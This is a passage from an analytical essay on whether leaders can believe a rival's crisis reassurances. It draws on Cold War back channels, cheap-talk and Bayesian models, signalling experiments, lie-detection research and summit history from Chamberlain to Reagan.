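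The same deniability makes it hard for the recipient to know whose views he is hearing. When Robert Kennedy visited the embassy on 23 October, he told Dobrynin that he had come on his own, without the president's instructions. Yet he wrote in his memorandum to the president that he had made the points "as you suggested". Dobrynin passed the false statement on to Moscow, adding his own opinion that Kennedy was trying to justify a hasty decision in which the brothers were not entirely confident. Three days later, Feklisov repeatedly asked Scali to confirm that he spoke for the White House, and Scali did so that evening. The president, for his part, was sure, wrongly, that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev.

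A go-between's interpretation is often useful. Dobrynin reported that he had never seen Kennedy so upset, and Moscow probably learned something from this that it could not have learned from the terms alone. But the reader of such a report can't easily separate what the other side said from the messenger's interpretation. On a written hotline, the translators at least have the sender's exact words.

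### Kissinger and Dobrynin

Richard Nixon dealt with the problem of authority soon after taking office. In February 1969 he told Dobrynin in person to take sensitive matters to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. Kissinger and Dobrynin met regularly for years, often in the White House, and each knew that the other was reporting to his country's leaders. In 2007 the US State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry jointly published both men's records up to 1972, so historians can compare them meeting by meeting.

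One early exchange concerned the 1962 settlement. The two governments had never turned it into a formal agreement, so nobody was quite sure what it covered. In August 1970 the Soviet chargé, Yuli Vorontsov, asked Kissinger whether it still applied, and Kissinger confirmed it did. A few weeks later American spy planes photographed what looked like a Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos in Cuba. Kissinger told Dobrynin privately that Washington would regard a base as a violation. In early October Dobrynin brought back a reply that the Soviet Union was not building one and would respect the settlement.

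Moscow learned from the exchange what the Americans would not accept, and both governments avoided a public confrontation. It is less clear that the exchange corrected a false fear. The photographs had shown real construction, and the Soviets may have changed their plans and denied the original ones. Washington could check the denial only by sending more planes.

Secrecy also caused problems inside the American government. The official American negotiators did not know what Kissinger was telling Dobrynin about limits on nuclear arms. Their leader, Gerard Smith, later complained that Kissinger had given Dobrynin the impression that an agreement could leave out missiles on submarines, which the delegation had been trying to include. A private channel between two well-connected men can leave a government with two positions, much as the hotline did in Moscow in June 1967.

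### Gordievsky and the war scare of 1983

Oleg Gordievsky is the best candidate for an informal intermediary who corrected a mistaken belief, although Moscow never asked him to carry a message. He was a KGB officer who had secretly worked for British intelligence since 1974. The KGB posted him to London in 1982, where he saw the instructions for Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. KGB stations had to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings. Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues thought the danger was exaggerated but reported alarming details because Moscow wanted them. Officials in Moscow then treated these reports as reasons to worry more.

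In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise in which officers practiced the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. East-West relations were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, according to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters wrongly told its stations that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet commanders also put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the Western alert level in response.

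Historians disagree about how close this came to war. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not think war was imminent and were mostly making propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside experts with access to secret files, sharply criticized that conclusion and judged that the fear may well have been real. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, who helped get the board's report released in 2015, largely agrees with it. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that the Soviets knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYaN was a slow bureaucratic project rather than a sign of panic.

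Miles is more persuasive about the leaders than about the armed forces. No known Politburo record shows its members expecting an attack that week, but there is fairly good evidence that the aircraft were put on alert. The alert doesn't prove that anyone expected war, since careful commanders may take precautions during a rival's exercise. Soviet leaders could also have feared an American attack in general without thinking that this exercise was the start of one.

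Gordievsky explained the Soviets' general fear of attack to the West. The British passed a version of his reports to the CIA without naming him. Ronald Reagan had assumed that Soviet leaders knew the United States would never attack first. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended one. This was two years before he first met Mikhail Gorbachev. In his memoirs, he wrote that he had been surprised to discover that many Soviet officials truly feared America.

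Gordievsky probably contributed to this change but is unlikely to have caused it alone. His reports on the exercise may not have reached Reagan by the time of the diary entry. That autumn Reagan had also watched a television film about nuclear war and attended a briefing on American war plans, both of which depressed him. Margaret Thatcher, who knew of Gordievsky's reports, was also urging Reagan to take Soviet fears seriously.

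Gordievsky could tell London and Washington that Moscow was afraid, but he could not tell Moscow that NATO meant no harm without exposing himself. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters in Brussels, may have given Moscow that reassurance. He later said he had reported during the exercise that NATO was not preparing to attack. Apart from his own account, there is little evidence of what effect this had.

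## Why would a leader believe an enemy's reassurance?

Rainer Rupp, who may have calmed Moscow in 1983, was spying for the Soviet bloc, so his readers had little reason to think he was trying to lull them. A reassurance on a hotline lacks that advantage because it comes from the government whose attack the recipient fears. As the CIA analysts pointed out in 1961, an attacker would also claim to want peace.

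A reassurance can still be informative if a peaceful rival is more likely to send it than a rival about to strike. The recipient has to judge how large that difference is, and for a plain denial it is small.

### When talk can inform

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it does the speaker no harm in itself, so a liar can make it as easily as an honest speaker. Whether the listener learns anything from it depends on what a liar would gain. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of an employer who can't check what applicants tell him and has a well-paid job for an experienced applicant and a badly paid one for a beginner. Normally all the applicants would claim experience. But if the well-paid job is flying an airliner and the other is serving the passengers, applicants have a reason to be honest about their flying hours, because a beginner who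 lied would have to fly a plane without the experience to do it safely.

The CIA analysts' runaway missile is a similar case, since a false report of one would only put the enemy on guard.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled communication between two sides whose interests only partly match. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, such as how dangerous the sender is on a scale from 0 to 1. He sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither could do better by changing only his own strategy, the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and truthfully reports which interval he falls in, but nothing more precise.

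In a standard version of the model, danger ranges from 0 to 1 and every level is equally likely. The receiver wants his level of alert to match the danger, and the sender always wants it to be 0.1 lower. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would understate every figure, and the receiver would stop believing them. The most the sender can credibly say is "low" for anything below 0.7 and "high" for anything above it. The receiver then sets his alert at the middle of the interval, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A sender whose true level is exactly 0.7 wants an alert of 0.6, halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which word he uses. Below 0.7 he prefers to say "low" and above it "high", so he has no reason to lie. If the sender wants the alert to be lower by 0.25 or more, the receiver can learn nothing from his messages.

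In this example the reassuring message is also the vaguer one, since "low" has to cover 70% of the scale.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes two extremes. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver might as well ignore the message. A peaceful state and its frightened rival are close to the first extreme, because both would like the rival to know the truth, while an attacker and his victim are close to the second. The recipient of a hotline message doesn't know which situation he is in and hopes to learn this from the message itself.

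Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Part of his answer is that each state has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and has reasons to misrepresent it. In his model, one state decides how much to take from another, which then either accepts the loss or goes to war. Suppose the second state can first announce what it would fight for. If the first state believed these announcements, the second would always make whichever one led to the smallest loss, whatever it meant to do. So the first state learns nothing from them, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

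Fearon's model is about states that exaggerate their willingness to fight, but he adds that a state may also hide its strength or resolve to protect a first strike or to avoid looking like the aggressor. An attacker who sends a false reassurance is doing this. Attackers and peaceful states both want the recipient to relax, so they send the same message. Milley's assurance to Li in 2020 was cheap talk because a general planning an attack could have said the same thing.

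### How far a message should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest to use with odds, where an even chance is 1 to 1 and a 75% chance is 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the message arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if an attack is coming, divided by its probability if none is coming. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

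Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will attack. Suppose also that 95% of peaceful states in the rival's position would send a denial, and that 90% of attackers would too. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so a denial lowers the leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 50% to about 49%.

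Suppose the rival instead orders a stand-down that the leader can check, such as returning bombers to bases where the leader's satellites can count them. If 70% of peaceful states would do this but only 10% of attackers would, the ratio is 0.10/0.70, or one-seventh, and the leader's belief that the rival plans to attack falls to 12.5%.

| What the leader sees | Peaceful states | Attackers | Belief in attack, starting from 50% |
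|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 95% | 90% | 49% |
| No denial | 5% | 10% | 67% |
| A checkable stand-down | 70% | 10% | 12.5% |
| No stand-down | 30% | 90% | 75% |

On these numbers, a denial hardly helps, but staying silent does real harm, so there is good reason to send one. Repeating the denial adds almost nothing, because an attacker who lied the first time will lie again. The three in ten peaceful states that don't stand down end up looking more dangerous than before.

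What the leader should do at 12.5% depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If being caught unprepared would be ten times as bad as a needless alert, he should stay on alert as long as the chance of attack is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so even the stand-down doesn't quite justify relaxing. If he is thinking of striking first, and starting a needless war would be as bad as suffering an attack, he should hold back whenever the chance is below half. The stand-down puts the chance well below half, while the denial puts it only one percentage point below, which is too small a margin to rely on when deciding whether to go to war. A reassurance can therefore prevent a needless war without convincing anyone that the rival is friendly.

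### What a liar stands to lose

Some theorists think that talk between enemies can be credible because lying can hurt a state later. Anne Sartori argues in *The Might of the Pen* (2003) that states deal with each other repeatedly, so one caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. A state that values being believed will therefore often tell the truth.

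*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports that Sartori's later study of disputes between 1816 and 1993 found that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting, but only if the sender had already invested heavily in its credibility by using force.

Reputation is probably least reliable as a sign of honesty when a state is about to start a major war, which is the case that matters most here. Such a state may not care whether anyone believes it next year. It may even have told the truth about small things for years so that its one big lie would work.

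Trager gives a different reason to believe private words, which is that even a private threat is risky to make. A state that receives one may arm, look for new allies or strike first, so a state that isn't serious will usually keep quiet. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply did Germany no direct harm and committed it to very little, yet the Russians took it seriously, and one of their diplomats later said it was why they gave up the idea of war.

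That works for threats but not for reassurance. A bluffer has a reason not to threaten, because a threat can provoke the reaction he fears, but an attacker has a reason to offer reassurance, because it encourages the other side to lower its guard. A version of this problem appears in Trager's model, where a state determined to fight may hide its intention in order to catch its rival unprepared, even though a clear warning might have persuaded the rival to give way and so prevented the war.

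Privacy makes concessions easier. Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) argues that a private threat can be as compelling as a public one, even if it is less credible, because a leader can give in to it without his own public seeing. Privacy also made Robert Kennedy's offer on the Turkish missiles possible. An offer of a concession is better evidence of peaceful intentions than a denial, but a state playing for time might also promise a concession that it wouldn't have to deliver for four or five months.

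*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 to find out what influenced the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions had the most influence, and private statements had more than public ones, which were noisier. This is encouraging for anyone with a private channel, but the Americans were judging how willing the Soviets were to fight. They may have been slower to believe private reassurances.

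### Experiments with costless threats

Historical records rarely separate words from the actions that go with them, so Tingley and Walter studied words alone in a laboratory game that undergraduates played for money. One player, the defender, faced eight entrants in turn. Each entrant could challenge the defender or stay out, and the defender could fight a challenge or give way. A third of the defenders were strong, meaning they earned more by fighting, and the rest earned more by giving way. The entrants knew these odds and could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers, but they didn't know whether the defender was strong.

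The students went through this five times without communicating. The experimenters then let the defender send each entrant a message saying whether he would fight. Only that entrant saw it, so the defender faced no penalty for bluffing. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight, and every entrant should ignore the threat.

In the first round, 83% of entrants challenged the defender when there were no messages, but only 38% did after a threat. The effect was smaller in the second round and then faded, and by the later rounds a threat made a challenge slightly more likely. By then entrants could judge the defender by what he had done rather than what he said. A threat still had a small effect when the defender had already backed down once, with 85% of entrants challenging him instead of 95%.

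Threats also seem to have influenced the people who made them. Defenders were about 16% more likely to fight in the first round after threatening to, although there were only 16 of them and the result falls just short of statistical significance. Tingley and Walter suspect that some students understood the game better than others, and that a threat showed the entrant that the defender was one of those who did. Defenders might also have followed through because they disliked lying or being inconsistent.

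Everyone played the silent version first, so practice may account for part of the drop in challenges. A more serious limitation for this subject is that the messages were threats rather than reassurances. A leader who believes a false reassurance may lose his air force on the ground, so he will want much better evidence than an entrant who risked only a little money by believing a false threat. The fading effect is also discouraging, because messages mattered most when the players had nothing else to go on, and two hostile governments usually have long memories of each other's behavior.

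Other experiments have given mixed results. In *Credible Threats* (2025), threats changed what players believed, deterred their opponents and made costly punishment more common. Tingley and Walter cite earlier bargaining experiments in which talk made little difference, or helped liars only until the other players punished them. They also describe a study by Majeski and Fricks that comes closest to testing reassurance. In it, talk made players more likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. A peaceful state and a frightened one have at least as much reason to cooperate as those players, but the frightened state doesn't know that its rival is peaceful.

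### Steps that cost something

A peaceful state can also send a costly signal, which means doing something that an attacker would be less willing to do. For example, it can give up the chance of a surprise attack. This is a great sacrifice for an attacker but a small one for a state that never meant to attack.

Fearon's examples of costly signals are building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. A leader can use these to show that he will fight, and Fearon warns that they may make war more likely. To reassure an enemy, a state has to do roughly the opposite, for example by cutting its forces, passing up an easy chance to expand or buying weapons that are mainly useful for defense.

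Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that such steps can work if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain and test a version of his model in which two players choose twice whether to cooperate. Each may be benign or hostile, and neither knows which the other is. A benign player likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a cooperative partner.

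The outcome depends mainly on how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second. If the first-round stakes are relatively very low, a hostile player will cooperate to win trust and then betray it when the stakes are higher. If they are very high, even a benign player won't dare to cooperate. In between, benign players cooperate and hostile ones don't, so a single move shows which type a player is. Kydd argued that this middle range exists however suspicious the players are at the start, and that more suspicious players need to begin with smaller stakes.

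Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them students, play the game at Purdue University. They told each player the chance that his partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. They also varied the first-round stakes, from a fifth to twice the size of the second-round stakes. After the first round, each player guessed his partner's type and said how sure he was. The players could not send messages.

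Cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Players also trusted a partner more if the partner had cooperated at higher stakes. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round after medium stakes in the first, as Kydd's model implies.

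But players cooperated much less than the model implies. When they started with only a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs in which both were benign failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reassure a badly frightened enemy, especially since these players knew the rules and the odds and had no more than a dollar or two to lose.

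Kydd's method also takes time. He applies his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had several years to reassure the West, while a leader on a hotline may have an hour. Steps a state can take in an hour are easy to misread, since bombers returning to base look much like bombers on their way to attack. Even a message that would be easy to fake is useful here, because the sender can tell the recipient which movement to watch for and what it means.

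### Facts the recipient can check

A sender who has no time for costly steps can still mention facts that the recipient can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Johnson moved some way towards verifiable disclosure in 1967 when he reminded Kosygin that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were. Few governments would make such a claim if it were false, because the recipient would soon find out and become more suspicious.

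To be believable, a reassurance must include a fact that the recipient can check quickly with his own sources and that would probably be false if an attack were coming. Moscow could easily confirm that the president was spending the weekend at his country house, but a president can order an attack from there.

The sender still chooses which facts to mention. He can describe his carriers accurately and leave out his submarines. A peaceful state may also have good reasons to say nothing. Hu Bo argues, in China's case, that the weaker side can't safely be as open as the stronger one. If many peaceful states refuse to disclose anything, a refusal is weaker evidence of hostile intent, but their rivals stay afraid.

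### When somebody planted the belief

A deceiver will usually try to make a leader almost certain that an attack is coming, whereas an honest misperception often leaves him unsure. Suppose the deceived leader puts the chance of attack at 95% (odds of 19 to 1). With the same illustrative numbers as before, a denial lowers that to 94.7%, and the checkable stand-down lowers it only to about 73%. A second step of the same strength would lower it to about 28%. But the second step would have to be one that an attacker would still be reluctant to take after faking the first, and by then the leader may have acted.

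The deceiver can also give the leader a reason to dismiss the denial before it arrives. Fearon describes a similar case from July 1914, although nobody had planted the belief and the message was a warning rather than a reassurance. On 18 July the German state secretary for foreign affairs, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia would have reason to give them even if it didn't intend to fight.

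An adviser who wanted his leader to fear an attack could do the same thing deliberately. He might say that the enemy will deny everything and will probably send a few bombers home for the satellites to see. A leader who accepts this will no longer think that attackers rarely stage a stand-down. If he believes that 60% of them would, instead of 10%, then seeing one lowers his belief that an attack is coming only from 95% to 94%, even though it required a real sacrifice from the rival.

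A reassurance may even backfire. Suppose the leader thinks that 90% of attackers would send him a denial but only 60% of peaceful states would, since a peaceful state might see no reason to raise the subject. A denial then raises his estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 60%. This danger arises when a reassurance is unexpected. It was probably smaller in 2020, when Li presumably knew why Milley was calling.

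The experiments provide little evidence about how people recover from a planted belief, because Yoder and Haynes told their players the true odds, so the distrustful players were right. Seeming sincere would not help the rival much either, because the deceiver can also warn the leader to expect that.

A rival may reassure a leader more effectively by challenging the report that caused the fear. A report that an attack is coming raises the odds of one only if the source would be less likely to make it when no attack was coming. If the leader discovers that his source would have reported an attack in any case, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and his belief should return to what it was before he heard it. A rival who knew that the report placed two divisions at a certain crossroads could invite the leader to send someone to look.

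However, the rival has to know what the leader has been told, and the leader may not want to reveal it, because that could expose a source he still trusts. The leader also needs to check the reassurance through a channel the deceiver doesn't control. If the intelligence service that supplied the false report also interprets the satellite photographs, it may give him an explanation for the empty crossroads before he sees them.

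## Does knowing the other leader help?

A dishonest adviser can't easily control a leader's own impression of his rival. If the two have met, the leader can use that impression to judge whether his rival would lie about an attack. Leaders often trust such impressions. Margaret Thatcher met Mikhail Gorbachev in 1984, a few months before he came to power, and said afterwards that she liked him and that "we can do business together".

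Thatcher turned out to be right, but other leaders have been badly wrong. Good evidence shows that leaders rely on personal impressions, but the evidence that those impressions are accurate is much weaker.

### How a meeting might reveal intentions

Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, uses neuroscience to dispute the view that conversation between leaders is cheap talk. Many scholars of international relations hold that view because each leader has reasons to mislead the other. Holmes's argument draws on mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a person performs an action and when that person watches someone else perform it. De Posch (2018), reviewing Holmes's later book, describes a mirror system in the brain that intuitively simulates other people's intentions. If this is right, two leaders who meet in person would learn something about each other that they couldn't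 get from a letter.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much mirror neurons contribute to understanding other people. Even if Holmes is right about them, they would presumably help most in detecting what someone feels now or is about to do, so a meeting might not reveal a leader's plan to attack next month.

Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) examines how enemies come to trust each other. According to van de Wetering's review, the process requires a "security dilemma sensibility", which is roughly an awareness that the other side may be acting out of fear. Leaders who have it judge each other's trustworthiness by what they say and how they behave in person. If all goes well, they start to identify with each other's interests and eventually stop calculating the risk of betrayal. A leader who trusted a rival that much would believe a reassuring message at once, even if it was false.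 Such trust is also uncommon. Only one of Wheeler's three cases ended in both this kind of trust and an agreement, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4*, a set of scholarly reviews.

Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, try to explain why some leaders bond and others don't. Drawing on the sociologist Randall Collins, they propose four conditions: the leaders must be physically together, keep outsiders away, focus on the same thing and share a mood. They predict no bond, or a hostile one, if any condition is missing. The theory is hard to test, since it may be difficult to tell a shared mood from the bond it is supposed to produce. Meeting the conditions is also weak evidence of honesty, because a charming liar could meet all four.

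Hall and Yarhi-Milo make a more modest claim in *The Personal Touch* (2012), arguing that leaders treat their impressions of each other as credible evidence of sincerity, alongside costly signals. This could be true even if the impressions were worthless as evidence.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by Yarhi-Milo, argues that leaders rely on personal impressions because they are vivid. People remember a tense conversation better than a table of missile numbers, so it comes to mind more easily when they form a judgment. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. Leaders repeatedly cited their personal impressions, while intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from weapons, which they had the staff and training to count.

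The agencies' method wasn't reliable either. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated from the pace of German rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. In the 1980s American analysts overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which led them to overstate Soviet hostility.

### How well people spot lies

People are only slightly better than chance at telling when someone is lying, which gives some reason to doubt that meetings reveal leaders' intentions. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. Their judgments were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 61% of true statements as true, but only 47% of lies as lies.

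These figures fit into the calculation from the previous section. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance of attack, and that his rival would deny it to his face either way. The rival denies it, and the leader judges him honest. People judge 61% of truth-tellers and 53% of liars to be honest, so the likelihood ratio is 0.53/0.61, or about 0.87. The leader's belief in an attack should fall from 50% to about 46%. The checkable stand-down in the earlier example lowered it to 12.5%.

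Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies much. Police officers, judges and other supposed experts did no better than anyone else when they judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo later looked for individuals with a rare gift for it, which a few politicians might have, and found none. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best score was about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guesser would have managed. This is partly because liars show few signs that they are lying. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, but researchers who examined 158 possible signs of lying found that most had no connection with it.

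Two of Bond and DePaulo's findings are especially awkward for face-to-face diplomacy. People were more likely to think someone honest when they talked to him themselves than when they watched from outside, but they were no better at catching his lies. And people who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. A leader desperate to prevent a war might therefore seem less honest than a relaxed one who is planning it.

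Most of the judges in the experiments were students, and the typical statement lasted 52 seconds and came from a stranger. Leaders at summits talk for hours and know something about each other's interests and past behavior. Bond and DePaulo say that outside the laboratory people usually discover a lie days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. So there is reason to expect leaders to do better than students over time, though not by being better at reading faces.

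### Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938

In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler three times to negotiate over the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. After the first meeting he told his colleagues he was satisfied that Hitler would not go back on his word. He wrote to his sister that he had seen "hardness & ruthlessness" in Hitler's face but had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon".

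Holmes's 2018 book, *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, separates Chamberlain's private intuitions about Hitler from his public statements. The distinction is fair, since a politician may publicly praise an agreement he privately doubts. But Chamberlain's letter to his sister was also private. He seems to have noticed Hitler's ruthlessness and trusted him anyway.

Yarhi-Milo shows that Chamberlain already thought Hitler's aims were limited before the two met. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, he argued that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would go against Hitler's policy of uniting Germans. The meetings made this belief harder to change. That winter, intelligence reports suggested that Hitler was considering an attack in the west, and most of the cabinet began to have doubts. But Chamberlain preferred the optimistic reports of his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, who also put great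 weight on Hitler's personal assurances.

On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Three days later Chamberlain told the cabinet that nobody could rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders. Yarhi-Milo thinks the invasion affected Chamberlain so strongly partly because Hitler had broken a promise made to him in person. That may be so, but his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had lost faith in Hitler months earlier without having received such a promise. In September 1938 Halifax objected that Hitler was dictating terms as if he had won a war.

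Halifax had made a similar mistake. He spent three hours with Hitler in November 1937 and concluded that the Germans had "no policy of immediate adventure". Germany annexed Austria four months later. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had relied largely on what the Nazis said and wrote publicly, and had been warning since 1934 that Hitler meant to change the map of Eastern Europe.

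### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1961

The June 1961 Vienna summit went badly for John F. Kennedy, who said afterwards that Khrushchev "just beat the hell out of me". Holmes and Wheeler argue that the two men came to understand each other's intentions better but formed a hostile bond, with Khrushchev dominating. As evidence of the better understanding, they cite Kennedy's statement that "at least we knew better at the end where we both stood". But Kennedy was speaking to the American public, and he had reason to present a bad meeting as useful.

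Kennedy predicted a cold winter, so he probably did learn that Khrushchev was serious about Berlin. But knowing Khrushchev didn't help him the following year, when he believed Soviet assurances that there were no offensive weapons in Cuba.

Khrushchev may have wrongly concluded from the Vienna summit that Kennedy was weak and would put up with missiles in Cuba. Holmes and Wheeler say there is strong evidence that his domination of Kennedy there helped persuade him to send them. But two months before the summit, Kennedy had let the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba fail rather than send in American forces, so the meeting probably strengthened an opinion Khrushchev was already forming. Khrushchev also had other reasons to send the missiles, such as protecting Cuba and making up for the American lead in nuclear weapons.

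### Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985–88

Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev are the usual example of a friendship that ended an enmity. They first met in Geneva in November 1985 and held three more summits by mid-1988. Reagan already knew, partly from Gordievsky's reports, that Soviet leaders feared an American attack, but he still had to decide what Gorbachev wanted.

The Geneva meeting didn't convince Reagan that Soviet intentions had changed. According to Yarhi-Milo, he said in December 1985, in private as well as in public, that Gorbachev was still committed to traditional Soviet goals. In 1986 he had "no illusions" about Soviet intentions. He began to reconsider in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required larger cuts from the Soviet side. In 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections. By the middle of that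 year, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds about Soviet intentions.

This timing suggests that Gorbachev's actions mattered more than his charm. Reagan gave a good deal of credit to the "chemistry" between them, and he may have been right. Other Americans saw the same actions and drew different conclusions. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense until late 1987, never accepted that Soviet aims had changed, and the intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates until mid-1989. Neither Weinberger nor the analysts had spent much time with Soviet leaders. Perhaps Reagan and Shultz took the concessions seriously because they had come to know the men making them. But Weinberger had also been more hostile to begin with, and he thought Gorbachev's commitment to communism mattered most, so lack of contact may not explain his view.

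The meetings also let Reagan say what would convince him. He asked for a withdrawal from Afghanistan and gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, some of whom began to receive exit permits. Letting a few people emigrate was a small concession for Moscow, but Reagan took it as evidence that Gorbachev was responding to him. Making and answering such requests seems to be the most useful thing the two men did in private. It didn't require either of them to be good at spotting lies, and leaders could also do it by letter.

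All of this concerned the Soviet Union's long-term aims, though, whereas a hotline message usually concerns the next few hours.

### Telephone, video and text

Bond and DePaulo also compared how well people judged statements in different media.

| What the judges had | Correct judgments | Statements they thought true |
|---|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
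| Picture and sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

Judges who could see but not hear the speaker did no better than chance, so nearly all the useful information was in the words and the voice. In the few experiments that included written transcripts, readers did about as well as people who could hear the speaker. A leader who reads a hotline message therefore loses little ability to detect lies, since he would have had little of it in person. However, the transcripts recorded people speaking, whereas officials draft hotline messages with care, and prepared lies are somewhat harder to catch.

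An anxious but honest leader may seem more truthful by telephone than on a video call, because wanting to be believed made people look less truthful but didn't make them sound less so.

Leaders may lose the chance to form a relationship when they communicate at a distance. Holmes argues in William & Mary's *FaceTime vs. face time* (2017) that meeting in person produces deeper relationships and a better understanding of both friends and adversaries. In the theory he shares with Wheeler, any positive bond requires physical presence. If they are right, two leaders need to have met before a crisis starts to trust each other's messages during it.

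A crisis message would probably be more credible if the leaders already knew each other. In experiments on whether familiarity helps people judge honesty, they judged 56% of statements correctly if they had seen or heard the speaker before, and 52% if they hadn't. Across the research as a whole, people were also more inclined to believe someone familiar, which helps liars as much as honest people. Shultz trusted the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, enough to believe him in September 1987 when he said privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. The withdrawal began the following spring, but much the same kind of trust had led Chamberlain to believe Hitler's false assurances.

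The hotline exchanges of June 1967 suggest that leaders don't need to know each other, since Johnson and Kosygin had never met. Nobody can yet say whether acquaintance would help Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They met three times between May and November 2026, but the public record of those meetings is mostly official summaries, with nothing like Chamberlain's letters to show what either man privately concluded.

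Advisors can also become less willing to disagree with a president who knows the other leader. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence under Jimmy Carter, recalled that when briefing Carter, he had to bear in mind that the president had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Turner had not. If they disagreed about what Brezhnev would do next, Turner felt he had to allow that Carter might understand Brezhnev better. Carter met Brezhnev only once as president, in June 1979. Six months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter's view of Soviet intentions changed drastically.

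## Who interprets the message before the leader acts?

Llewellyn Thompson was less deferential than Turner. President Kennedy had met Khrushchev at Vienna the year before, but on 27 October 1962 Thompson told him he was wrong about what Khrushchev would accept. Kennedy and his advisors had all seen the same letters from Khrushchev but disagreed about what they meant. Even when a message comes straight from a rival, a leader usually relies on other people to explain the intent behind it, and their mistakes can matter as much as a translator's.

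### Khrushchev's two letters

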